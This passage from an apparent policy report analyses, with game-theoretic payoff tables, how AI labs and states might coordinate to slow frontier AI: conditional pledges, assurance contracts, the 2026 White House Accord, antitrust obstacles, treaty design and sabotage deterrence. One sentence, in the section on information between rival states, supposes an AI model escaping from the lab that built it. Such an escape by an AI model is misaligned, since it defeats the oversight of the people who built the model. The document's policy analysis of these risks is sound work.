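In the two-lab example, at risks of 20% and 40%, suppose each lab can sign a binding pledge to be careful if the other signs too. If both sign, each expects 50. If only one signs, the pledge has no effect, both labs go fast, and each expects 30.

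| | Other lab signs | Other lab refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab signs** | 50 | 30 |
| **Lab refuses** | 30 | 30 |

Signing is weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than refusing and sometimes better. A lab that promised unconditionally to be careful would get 16 if its rival went fast. The condition rules out that result, and it also rules out the 64 a lab would get by racing against a careful rival.

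Weak dominance is a fragile reason to sign, because a lab that expects its rival to refuse gains nothing by signing. If negotiating the pledge lowers a lab's payoff by 1, the lab should sign only if it thinks its rival has more than a 5% chance of signing. A lab with a big lead may refuse even if it expects its rival to sign. If it would win an all-out race 90% of the time, but a careful pace would let its rival draw level, its expected payoff is 54 from racing and 50 from a joint pledge.

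The example also assumes that the pledge is binding. Once both labs have signed, a lab that secretly goes fast still gets 64 instead of 50. The condition protects a lab from being the only one to sign, but preventing signatories from cheating requires inspections and penalties.

### When a third lab can stay out

In a three-lab version of this example, a fast lab is still four times as likely to win as each careful one, and the risk of disaster is 20% with one fast lab, 40% with two and 70% with three. Without a pledge, all three go fast and each expects 10. If all three were careful, each would expect 33.

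Suppose the pledge takes effect once any two labs have signed, and binds only the signatories. These are a lab's expected payoffs:

| What the other two labs do | Lab signs | Lab stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Both sign | 33 | 53 |
| One signs | 13 | 10 |
| Neither signs | 10 | 10 |

A lab gains by signing only when its signature brings the pledge into effect. If the other two have already signed, it does better by racing against two careful rivals, so all three signing is not an equilibrium. Two labs may sign and get 13 each, slightly more than in an all-out race, while the third races and gets 53.

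Each lab would like to be the one that stays out, but the pledge doesn't specify which one that is. In one equilibrium, all three labs choose at random, each signing with a probability of 25%, and the pledge takes effect in only about 16% of cases.

A pledge that takes effect only if all three labs sign removes the incentive to free-ride, because a lab that stays out gets 10 instead of 33. But it gives every lab a veto. Mailath and Postlewaite's result on unanimous consent, described earlier, suggests that such agreements become harder to reach as the number of participants grows. A pledge that required every frontier developer in the world to sign would depend on the consent of the company least worried about the danger.

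### Refunds and bonuses

Economists call this kind of arrangement an assurance contract. In crowdfunding, for example, backers pay only if the total reaches a target. *Provision of Public Goods* (1989), by Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman, analyses such contracts when each contributor knows how much the project is worth to the others.

The bridge from the first section costs 100, and three residents value it at 50, 40 and 30. If they offer 40, 35 and 25, the town builds it and all of them gain. None can gain by offering less, because the town would then refund everyone and build nothing. It is also an equilibrium for all three to offer zero, in which case the bridge isn't built. Bagnoli and Lipman ruled out such failures with a stricter definition of equilibrium, in which people avoid dominated strategies and allow for small mistakes by others.

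In *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998), the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed that the organiser also pay a bonus to everyone who accepted if too few others did. Suppose that, in the two-lab example, a foundation promised 5 to any lab that signed alone. Signing would be worth 50 to a lab if the other lab signed and 35 if it didn't, compared with 30 for not signing. Both labs would therefore sign, and the foundation would pay nothing.

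A bonus overcomes a lab's pessimism about what its rivals will do, but not its temptation to free-ride. Under the two-of-three pledge, a lab that expects both others to sign still prefers the 53 it gets by staying out to the 33 it gets by signing. The sponsor also risks having to pay if it has misjudged a lab that would rather race, and a bonus large enough to interest a frontier developer would be expensive.

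### Signing and punishing

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds cheating and punishment to the choice of whether to sign an agreement. In its model, two developers race for a large prize over an average of 100 rounds. Safe work costs money and advances at speed 1. Unsafe work costs nothing extra and advances at a higher speed *s*, but a developer that wins by working unsafely loses everything with probability *p*.

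When the prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, the developers do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe once

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{s}$$

But developers copy whichever strategy earns more, so unsafe work tends to spread when the risk *p* is below 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* = 1.5, individual and joint interests conflict when the risk is between 33% and 78%.

In a simulation by Han and colleagues, each developer in a population of 100 could refuse the pledge and work safely or unsafely, sign and keep it, or sign and cheat. Another strategy was to sign, keep the pledge with other signatories, work unsafely against anyone who refused, and punish cheats by slowing them down.

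Below a risk of 33%, most developers refused the pledge and openly worked unsafely. In the lower part of the conflict range, the most successful strategy was to sign the pledge and punish. Refusing the pledge to work unsafely brought no advantage there because, as in the two-lab example, a developer that refused faced a fast rival. At higher risks, most developers worked safely without a pledge.

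The pledge did better than a rule that exposed every unsafe developer to punishment. When punishing slowed the rival a lot and the punisher only a little, that rule suppressed unsafe work even at low risks, where unsafe work left the developers jointly better off. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the rival, much unsafe work remained in the conflict range. The pledge reduced both problems, and results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing.

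The claim about over-regulation is less persuasive for catastrophic risks, because the model includes only the developers' payoffs. At a speed of 1.5, a 30% chance of disaster counts as acceptable in the model for the sake of innovation. People outside the industry who would be harmed might disagree. It is also unclear how one company could slow another that had cheated. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation, and they find that cheating persists when punishment is inefficient.

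### Clauses that loosen safeguards

Some developers have written conditions that work in reverse, allowing them to weaken their own safeguards if a rival is careless. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer.

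Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause, under which the company would also press the US government to regulate. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to hold back models with inadequate safeguards. It instead committed to matching or exceeding competitors' safety efforts, and to delaying development if it was in the lead and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

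The usual argument for such clauses is that one more unsafe model adds little danger when a rival has already released one. This is plausible for instructions on making a weapon, which anyone can use after the first release, but it is wrong if each developer adds its own danger. In the two-lab example, a second fast lab raises the risk from 20% to 40%.

Like the grim trigger described earlier, a clause of this kind can also deter rivals, but only if they know exactly what would set it off. Mistakes are also damaging. Suppose two labs have such clauses, and each has a 5% chance every year of wrongly concluding that the other has dropped its safeguards. The chance that at least one will relax its own safeguards within five years is then 40%. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts makes this less likely. A promise to restore safeguards once the rival did would also help by making the damage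 temporary.

### The pledges of 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic came close to offering the pledge in the two-lab example. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the antitrust researcher Felstead (2026) quotes the company as expecting to slow down or pause if other frontier developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". This expectation is not binding, and no rival had accepted the offer. Anthropic also noted that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates.

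Even so, the offer addressed a weakness of the best-known earlier appeal. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on all labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no lab paused. Felstead thinks this was obviously because no lab could be confident that the others would follow.

Five public steps followed between July and December:

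| Step | Does it depend on rivals? | What outsiders can check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Contains no promise to slow down | Who signed | None |
| Amodei's plan and the replies, 12 September | Evaluators do not; limits on speed do | Evaluators' access | Lost reputation |
| White House Accord, 29 September | No | Whether auditors and committees exist | None in the Accord |
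| Amodei's legislative principles, November | No, since a law would bind every company it covered | Audits and evaluators' findings | Whatever a law provided |
| Deadlines, 3 December | No | Whether each company meets its date | None in law |

The employees' petition described earlier, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), calls for an international pacing effort. Its website lists 1,171 signatories, slightly fewer than Axios reported. They include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

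Common knowledge can be enough to secure cooperation in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, which is what the signatories' account of competitive pressure suggests they face.

Amodei's September essay set out three steps. In the first, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did. The second, common limits on speed, required agreement across the industry, and the third required agreement among governments. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the other leaders responded within nine hours. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

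None of these replies committed a company to a particular pace. The same day, Altman announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year, saying it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This is better evidence than the replies because it involved giving something up. But a company may have other reasons to delay a share sale, and a delay does not limit how fast it develops models.

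David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that served the companies themselves. Refusal would be weaker evidence than he suggests, because in a prisoner's dilemma even a lab that sincerely wanted a slowdown would refuse to go first. If OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed down together, their competitors could still have benefited without slowing down themselves. A more revealing test is whether a lab publishes the exact terms on which it would slow down, since a lab that is bound only if others join has much less to lose.

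### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name his administration uses for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls that they agreed to establish:

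1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and guard against unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord creates no legal duties, and Trump said companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

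Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race. Each company still decides how much computing power to use for capability research, so it gains as much as before from speeding up. Writing the four layers into law would make them binding but would not change this incentive. The audits could reduce risk by getting companies to do more safety work. In Gan's model, however, companies that had to raise their safety share from 5% of computing power to 25% would also raise their capability share, from 50% to 75%.

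That last result arises partly because Gan leaves out the revenue from serving customers during the race. Those two shares add up to 100%, so the labs would have no computing power left for customers. A real company would want to keep its customer revenue, so it would probably speed up less. The main conclusion doesn't depend on this omission, because nothing in the Accord makes speed less profitable.

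There is still a reasonable case for the Accord as a first step. A company can't make its restraint depend on its rivals' conduct unless someone can observe that conduct, which an independent auditor could do. Regular meetings could also produce shared definitions of what counts as careful, which any later contract or law would need. Gan's model can't capture these benefits because its labs choose their speed once and never respond to what they learn. The Accord's text also leaves open whether its measures could become law.

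The Accord would be a better first step if its audits informed rivals. As Gan notes, it does not require companies to publish the results. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company limits its pace because its rivals would notice a breach and respond, but a report that goes only to the company's own board does not alert them.

Public promises may also be slightly easier to enforce than the Accord suggests. Han and colleagues point out that governments can support voluntary standards by enforcing laws against deceptive business practices. A company that advertised its compliance with the Accord while ignoring it might face a case under these laws, but a company that said nothing about its compliance would be harder to pursue.

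### From principles to deadlines

In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, accept tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over all the work of building the next generation of AI, and would pace frontier development more generally. The last two principles deal with speed, which the Accord leaves out. A law based on them would stop companies within its reach from free-riding by refusing to sign a pledge.

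The principles are an early outline, and Amodei still opposes stopping development, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Anthropic says it has taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily. Those steps don't depend on what rivals do, so they give rivals no new reason to follow beyond the pressures Amodei calls a "race to the top".

The White House then set dates for the Accord. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that on 3 December the White House said the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

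Dates make the promises easier to check, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. It is harder to tell whether the auditor is any good. Companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, possibly before anyone has settled what controls the auditors should look for. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, they will repeat the arrangement that produced many false reports in Gujarat.

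### How companies kept earlier promises

American AI companies made voluntary promises to the White House in 2023 on matters such as testing, security and research on risks. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their public record in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model. The average score for this was 17%, and 11 companies got zero.

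Those scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. A company has good reasons not to publish details of its security, so a score of zero doesn't prove that it left its models unprotected. But a promise that outsiders can't check gives rivals little reason to keep their own promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making public commitments also publish verifiable evidence of how they meet them.

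An unconditional pledge lets each company decide how seriously to take it, and the least careful companies gain whatever advantage comes from ignoring it. Under a conditional pledge with good monitoring, a breach by one signatory would release the others, so every company would have a stake in its rivals' compliance.

### When a slowdown is a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to restrict supply or raise prices. An agreement to slow AI development could be one, even if its members want to prevent a disaster. Gan's common rule resembles a cartel agreement because it sets the pace that maximises the labs' joint payoff and leaves out the effect on customers. Under the rule, customers would get more computing power for existing models but would wait longer for better ones. Gan's model doesn't include prices, so it can't show whether customers would gain overall.

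Companies could want to slow down even if AI were safe, so their wish to do so is not evidence of danger. Suppose AI carried no risk, but going fast cost each lab in the two-lab example 10 more than being careful. Without a pact, both would go fast and expect 40 each. A pact to be careful would raise that to 50 each, but the delay would hurt customers. A regulator therefore needs evidence of the danger from someone other than the companies that want the agreement.

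American courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. Felstead warns that a coordinated pause could count as a limit on output, because the companies would agree to stop developing and releasing products.

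Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main American antitrust law. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not their customers.

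The legal risk of a conditional agreement depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which developers test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers pause work on similar models until it is safe to resume. Felstead sees little legal risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, but a great deal if the developers sign a formal agreement. A version in which each developer contracts separately with the same auditor is easier to defend, though one developer's failed test would still reduce another's output.

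Felstead points out that the commitments, notifications, verification and penalties that make a pause likely to hold are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement. The law therefore favours the kind of vague promises that game theory predicts will fail.

Companies can also be sued without signing anything. Nine days after Amodei's essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development in a way that could harm paying subscribers. The accusation does not show that an agreement existed, but it does show that talk of a slowdown can lead to legal costs.

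Legal costs weaken the conditional pledge. Suppose signing costs a lab 5 in legal expenses, whether or not its rival accepts. A lab could face these expenses even if its rival declines, because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has treated unaccepted invitations to collude as violations. Signing is then worth 45 if the other lab signs and 25 if it doesn't, while refusing is worth 30. A lab should sign only if it thinks its rival is at least 25% likely to sign. If a joint pledge cost each lab more than 20, neither would sign.

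### Exemption, guidance or neither

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The main argument for an exemption is that regulators alone can't remove the legal risk. Felstead points out that state attorneys general are not bound by federal decisions about whom to prosecute, and that private plaintiffs can claim triple damages. A company's lawyers may therefore advise against a pause even if federal officials support it.

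The main objection is that large companies want to protect themselves from competition, which the administration calls "moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". An exemption alone would give the companies little protection, because a slowdown that bound only today's leaders would help newcomers catch up. The objection is more serious if the leaders also obtain regulation that newcomers can't afford to comply with. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies asking for both regulation and an exemption.

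Guidance from regulators is a more modest option. An article in Lawfare proposed that the Justice Department and the FTC announce that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department expects to challenge a particular plan.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts which approach they preferred. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One noted that regulators can revise or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law, which is useful when the technology changes quickly. Another wanted clear limits because industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that suppress competition. The Chamber chose the experts and published their answers without names,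 so the answers are a sample of informed arguments, not a measure of professional opinion.

Others think companies need neither an exemption nor guidance. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. One of the Chamber's experts thought an ordinary standard-setting organisation might be enough. Another opposed an exemption, arguing that the government should regulate frontier AI directly and in advance rather than rely on companies whose incentives had not kept their models safe.

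The best legal option depends on what companies want to agree on. Existing law or guidance may be enough for sharing safety research and setting audit standards, which is most of what the Accord involves. Neither gives much protection to an agreement on the speed of AI development, because a favorable letter from the Justice Department doesn't stop a subscriber from suing.

Felstead's preferred solution for a pause is a law requiring developers to stop when their models cross specified danger thresholds, though he considers it the least likely option in the near term. Obeying such a law would not be a conspiracy, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. The law would also bind a third lab that didn't want to pause. An antitrust exemption only permits companies to agree, so that lab could still stay out and collect its payoff of 53.

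## Agreements among states

An American law can make American labs join a slowdown, but not Chinese ones. To limit AI development everywhere, governments have to agree with one another, and no higher authority can make them sign a treaty or keep it. Barrett points out in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN agency FAO, that a country can take a treaty-breaker to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force the offender to appear or to accept a punishment. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that every member does at least as well by staying in as by leaving.

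### Why large treaties tend to achieve little

Barrett's standard example has ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Every unit of pollution that any country cuts is worth 10 to each of the ten. A country that cuts *q* units pays *q*²/8, so each further unit costs more than the last.

A country acting alone cuts 40 units, because the next unit would cost it more than the 10 it gains. Countries that sign a treaty count one another's benefits as well as their own. If three sign, each cuts 120 units, the point at which the cost of the next unit reaches their combined gain of 30, while countries outside the treaty still cut 40.

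| Signatories | Cut by each signatory | Signatory's net benefit | Outsider's net benefit | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

When two countries have signed, a third gets 4,600 whether it joins or not, and Barrett assumes that it joins. A fourth would get 5,600 inside and 6,200 outside, so it stays out. The treaty stops at three members and achieves only 12% of the possible gain. If *w* is the benefit of each unit and *c* is the rate at which the cost of the next unit rises, the *k*th country to sign gains

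$$\frac{w^2}{2c}\,(k-1)(3-k)$$

This is negative for every country after the third, however many countries there are and however much they could gain together.

Larger treaties are possible in other versions of the model, but only when there is little to gain from them. Suppose each country's benefit is (100*Q* − *Q*²/2)/10, which levels off as the total cut *Q* approaches 100, and cutting *q* units costs it only *q*²/200. If signatories choose their cuts first and anticipate how outsiders will respond, all ten countries sign. But the treaty raises each country's cut only from 9.90 units to 9.99, and its net benefit by less than 0.01%.

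Signatories can punish a deserter only by cutting their own emissions less, and only as far as that is in their own interest. When there are many signatories, one departure changes their best choice very little, so the punishment is small. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) also studies countries that meet repeatedly and can renegotiate, and reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion.

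Frontier AI differs from this example in two ways. Most of its development takes place in the United States and China, and in Barrett's model, when a problem involves only two countries, both sign the treaty. But a country that stays out of an AI treaty benefits from others' efforts, as it would with a climate treaty, and might also overtake the members.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) models that second problem. Two states each choose whether to pause work on superintelligence or to race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both fear catastrophe enough, both pause. If both fear it much less than losing the race, both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, they may be in an assurance game, where trust alone could secure a treaty. In other cases, the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it, and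 a treaty then has to change the laggard's payoffs.

### How the Montreal Protocol kept its members

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the most successful environmental treaty, changed countries' payoffs in several ways. Countries agreed to freeze their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and by half from mid-1998. They later tightened these limits.

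The main penalty was a trade restriction. Members had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members, and later imports of products containing them. From 1993, a member's exports of the chemicals to non-members also counted towards its own limit. A country that stayed out would therefore lose customers and suppliers. Barrett (2008) writes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that members never had to impose the ban, because other countries believed the threat. The threat was credible because the ban also benefited members by stopping production from moving abroad.

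In Barrett's ten-country example, a country that leaves the full treaty gets 32,600 instead of 20,000. This gain of 12,600 would disappear if each of the nine remaining members could impose a penalty of 1,400 on it without losing anything themselves. The same penalty would also make joining at least as good as staying out at every earlier stage.

The treaty also made membership easier for developing countries. Those that used little of the chemicals could delay their cuts by ten years, and a 1990 amendment set up a fund to cover their costs. Richer countries had paid $2.27 billion into it by July 2007.

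The treaty took effect only after at least eleven countries or regional organisations, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. This protected the first to ratify from having to make cuts while most of the large users stayed out. Members also had to report their production, imports and exports every year.

Barrett acknowledges that ozone loss was an unusually easy problem to solve. It threatened many deaths from skin cancer, substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made the old chemicals were well placed to sell the new ones. Still, the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases shows the weakness of a treaty with a threshold but no effective penalty. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could refuse to join the next agreement unless it got a looser limit, so the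 penalty would work only if the country chose to accept it.

Conditional offers did no better, because they give reluctant states no new reason to act. In 1992, the European Community proposed a carbon tax on condition that other rich countries adopted one. It dropped the tax when they refused. Before the Kyoto Protocol, Europe offered to cut emissions by 15% if the others did the same, then settled for 8% when they refused.

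### A club with tariffs

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposes a club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and charge the same tariff on all imports from non-members. This penalizes non-members without requiring anyone to trace how a product was made. In simulations that divide the world into 15 regions, no region joins without a tariff.

In one example, the carbon price is $25 a ton and the other high-income countries have joined. Without tariffs, joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4% tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion better off. Of the $52.3 billion difference, $15.6 billion comes from avoiding other members' tariffs and $36.7 billion from imposing tariffs on the remaining outsiders. The gain from imposing tariffs disappears once every country has joined, but a country that left would then face tariffs from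 all the others. Even at 2%, those tariffs would cost the United States about $10 billion a year.

A small tariff can support only a moderate goal. With a target carbon price of $25 a ton, a 3% tariff secures all the possible gains from cooperation. With a target of $100 a ton, most regions would rather pay the tariff than comply at nearly every rate that Nordhaus tests, up to 10%.

These results also assume that outsiders don't retaliate. Nordhaus would change trade law to forbid retaliation, but a country that rejects the club might ignore that law too. Barrett warns that more severe threats are usually less believable, and that tariffs supporting a treaty others consider unfair could start a trade war.

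Nordhaus is also wary of payments between members. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can propose a new split of 110, 110 and 80, and two countries can overturn any later split in the same way. The ozone fund had less of this problem because it paid the costs of compliance, which left less to bargain over.

### The same devices for AI

Governments could adapt each of these devices to limits on AI development:

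| Device | What members must observe | Who punishes | Why a state would join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment only to members | Where the chips go | The few states that control the supply chain | To keep buying chips |
| Giving computing power or AI services to states that accept limits | Whether recipients keep to the limits | Donors, by withdrawing the benefits | To use AI without building frontier models |
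| Starting the limits only when states with most of the world's AI computing power have ratified | How much computing power each state has | Nobody, since a threshold only delays the start | To avoid slowing down alone |
| A tariff on all imports from non-members | Who has joined and who complies | Every member, at its own border | To avoid the tariff |

Like CFCs, chips are physical goods made by a small number of producers. Software written by an unsafe model is more like a product made with CFCs but not containing them. The ozone treaty's members considered banning such products too, but their experts found that a ban was not feasible.

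A chip embargo, unlike Nordhaus's tariff, loses the seller business. It is also a weaker threat against China because the United States has restricted chip sales there since 2022. Lifting the restrictions could instead reward China for joining an agreement, but the chips would help it race if the agreement failed.

Neither the United States nor China can easily coerce the other with tariffs, because each can retaliate on a large scale. Trade penalties are more promising for bringing in smaller countries after the two have agreed, but the two would still need some other reason to agree.

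### Trading technology for restraint

A state might join an agreement to gain access to the other side's discoveries. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager study a race between a leader and a laggard in which new technology benefits its owner but endangers everyone. The laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries don't divert it to weapons.

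Sharing technology can get a rival to stop racing when a promise of money would not. The leader could cancel payments once the rival had fallen too far behind to resume. Shared discoveries keep the rival close enough to start racing again, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its word. The rival can punish a breach by racing, and the leader can punish one by no longer sharing.

When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too large nor too small. This is plausibly because a distant laggard poses too little threat for the leader to make concessions, while a close one has too good a chance of winning to drop out. Each side must have some ability to detect cheating, but Stafford and Trager find that monitoring need not be perfect.

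The United States might share medical or energy discoveries with China in return for a limit on training more powerful models. Sharing frontier models would be harder to police. A commentary published by LawAI points out that a country could develop a better model in secret and give its rival an inferior one. It proposes a joint American and Chinese lab that would stay at the frontier, so that both countries would have the best AI. This solves the problem only while the joint lab is ahead of every secret project.

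States may find it easier to start by sharing safety technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing can signal that a country doesn't want a race, but it can also backfire, because some safety research makes models more capable or reveals secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues that the risk depends on the area of research.

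### What states learn about their rivals

Each state may learn from any inspection system how advanced its rival is. States that don't know this can start an unnecessary race. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how little progress Germany had made, and Albert Einstein later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, analyse when such knowledge makes a race safer. They extend Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which rivals give up safety for speed, by allowing the weaker side to win through luck. If *k* is a state's capability minus its spending on safety, state 1 wins with probability

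$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m(k_1-k_2)}}$$

The parameter *m*, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness, sets how much a lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance when *m* is 1 and a 99% chance when *m* is 10.

When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close cut safety to get ahead. The first effect is stronger unless decisiveness is high, so public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than each state knowing only its own. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the state with the highest *k* always wins, which is the most decisive case possible and helps explain their more pessimistic result.

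Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the new technology extends a known path. Much of AI's progress has come from scaling up known methods, which suggests that inspectors of states, like evaluators of companies, should report compliance but not exact capabilities. The race is more dangerous when the loser's work can also cause a disaster, because each state then relies partly on the other's caution. This applies to AI if a model can escape from the lab that comes second.

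An information exchange has no built-in penalty for deception, although either side can end the exchange if the other deceives it. A state would join if it feared overestimating its rival or wanted to show that it was not racing.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

States can also deter one another without signing anything. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state close to gaining decisive power through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could begin with cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the major powers' position.

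Deterrence works only if each state can see how close its rivals are to an AI breakthrough and is able to stop them. The threatened rival carries out the punishment. States may hold back to avoid an attack, even though they never agreed to join such a system.

If the two labs in the earlier example are states, a state that races against a careful rival expects a payoff of 64 instead of 50. Suppose successful sabotage reduces the racing state's payoff to 16. The threat of sabotage deters racing if the chance that the rival both notices the race and stops it is at least 14/48, or 29%. A rival that notices 60% of the time must succeed in about half of its attacks to deter racing.

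The rival must also be willing to attack. Suppose sabotage has a 50% chance of raising the attacker's payoff from 16 to 50, an average gain of 17. If the attack also had a 10% chance of starting a war, sabotage would be a bad choice if that war lowered the attacker's payoff by more than 170, and the other side might guess this.

Critics, including analysts at RAND, have questioned both steps. A state may be able to spread its computing across many sites, keep copies of its models, or make a software breakthrough that satellites cannot detect. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everybody would notice, whereas sabotage has to come before a breakthrough, when the evidence is ambiguous. A mistake could start a war over a harmless project. A state that expected sabotage might also hide its work or attack first.

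*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts that states would see a rival's superintelligence project as a threat calling for military action, but treats this as a reason not to race at all. *Against racing to AGI* allows for carefully designed deterrence alongside cooperation. Deterrence and cooperation are compatible if states first agree on what counts as a violation, since both sides would then know which projects risked an attack.

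### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out such rules in detail. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches the dangers of advanced AI, presented the draft at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI.

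The main limit is on the number of calculations used to train a model:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Prohibited |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> | Requires approval and monitoring |
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval or monitoring |

This is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so the treaty would have prohibited it.

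Inspectors would need to know where AI chips are and what they are being used for. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Governments would use sales records, electricity data, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to look for hidden chips.

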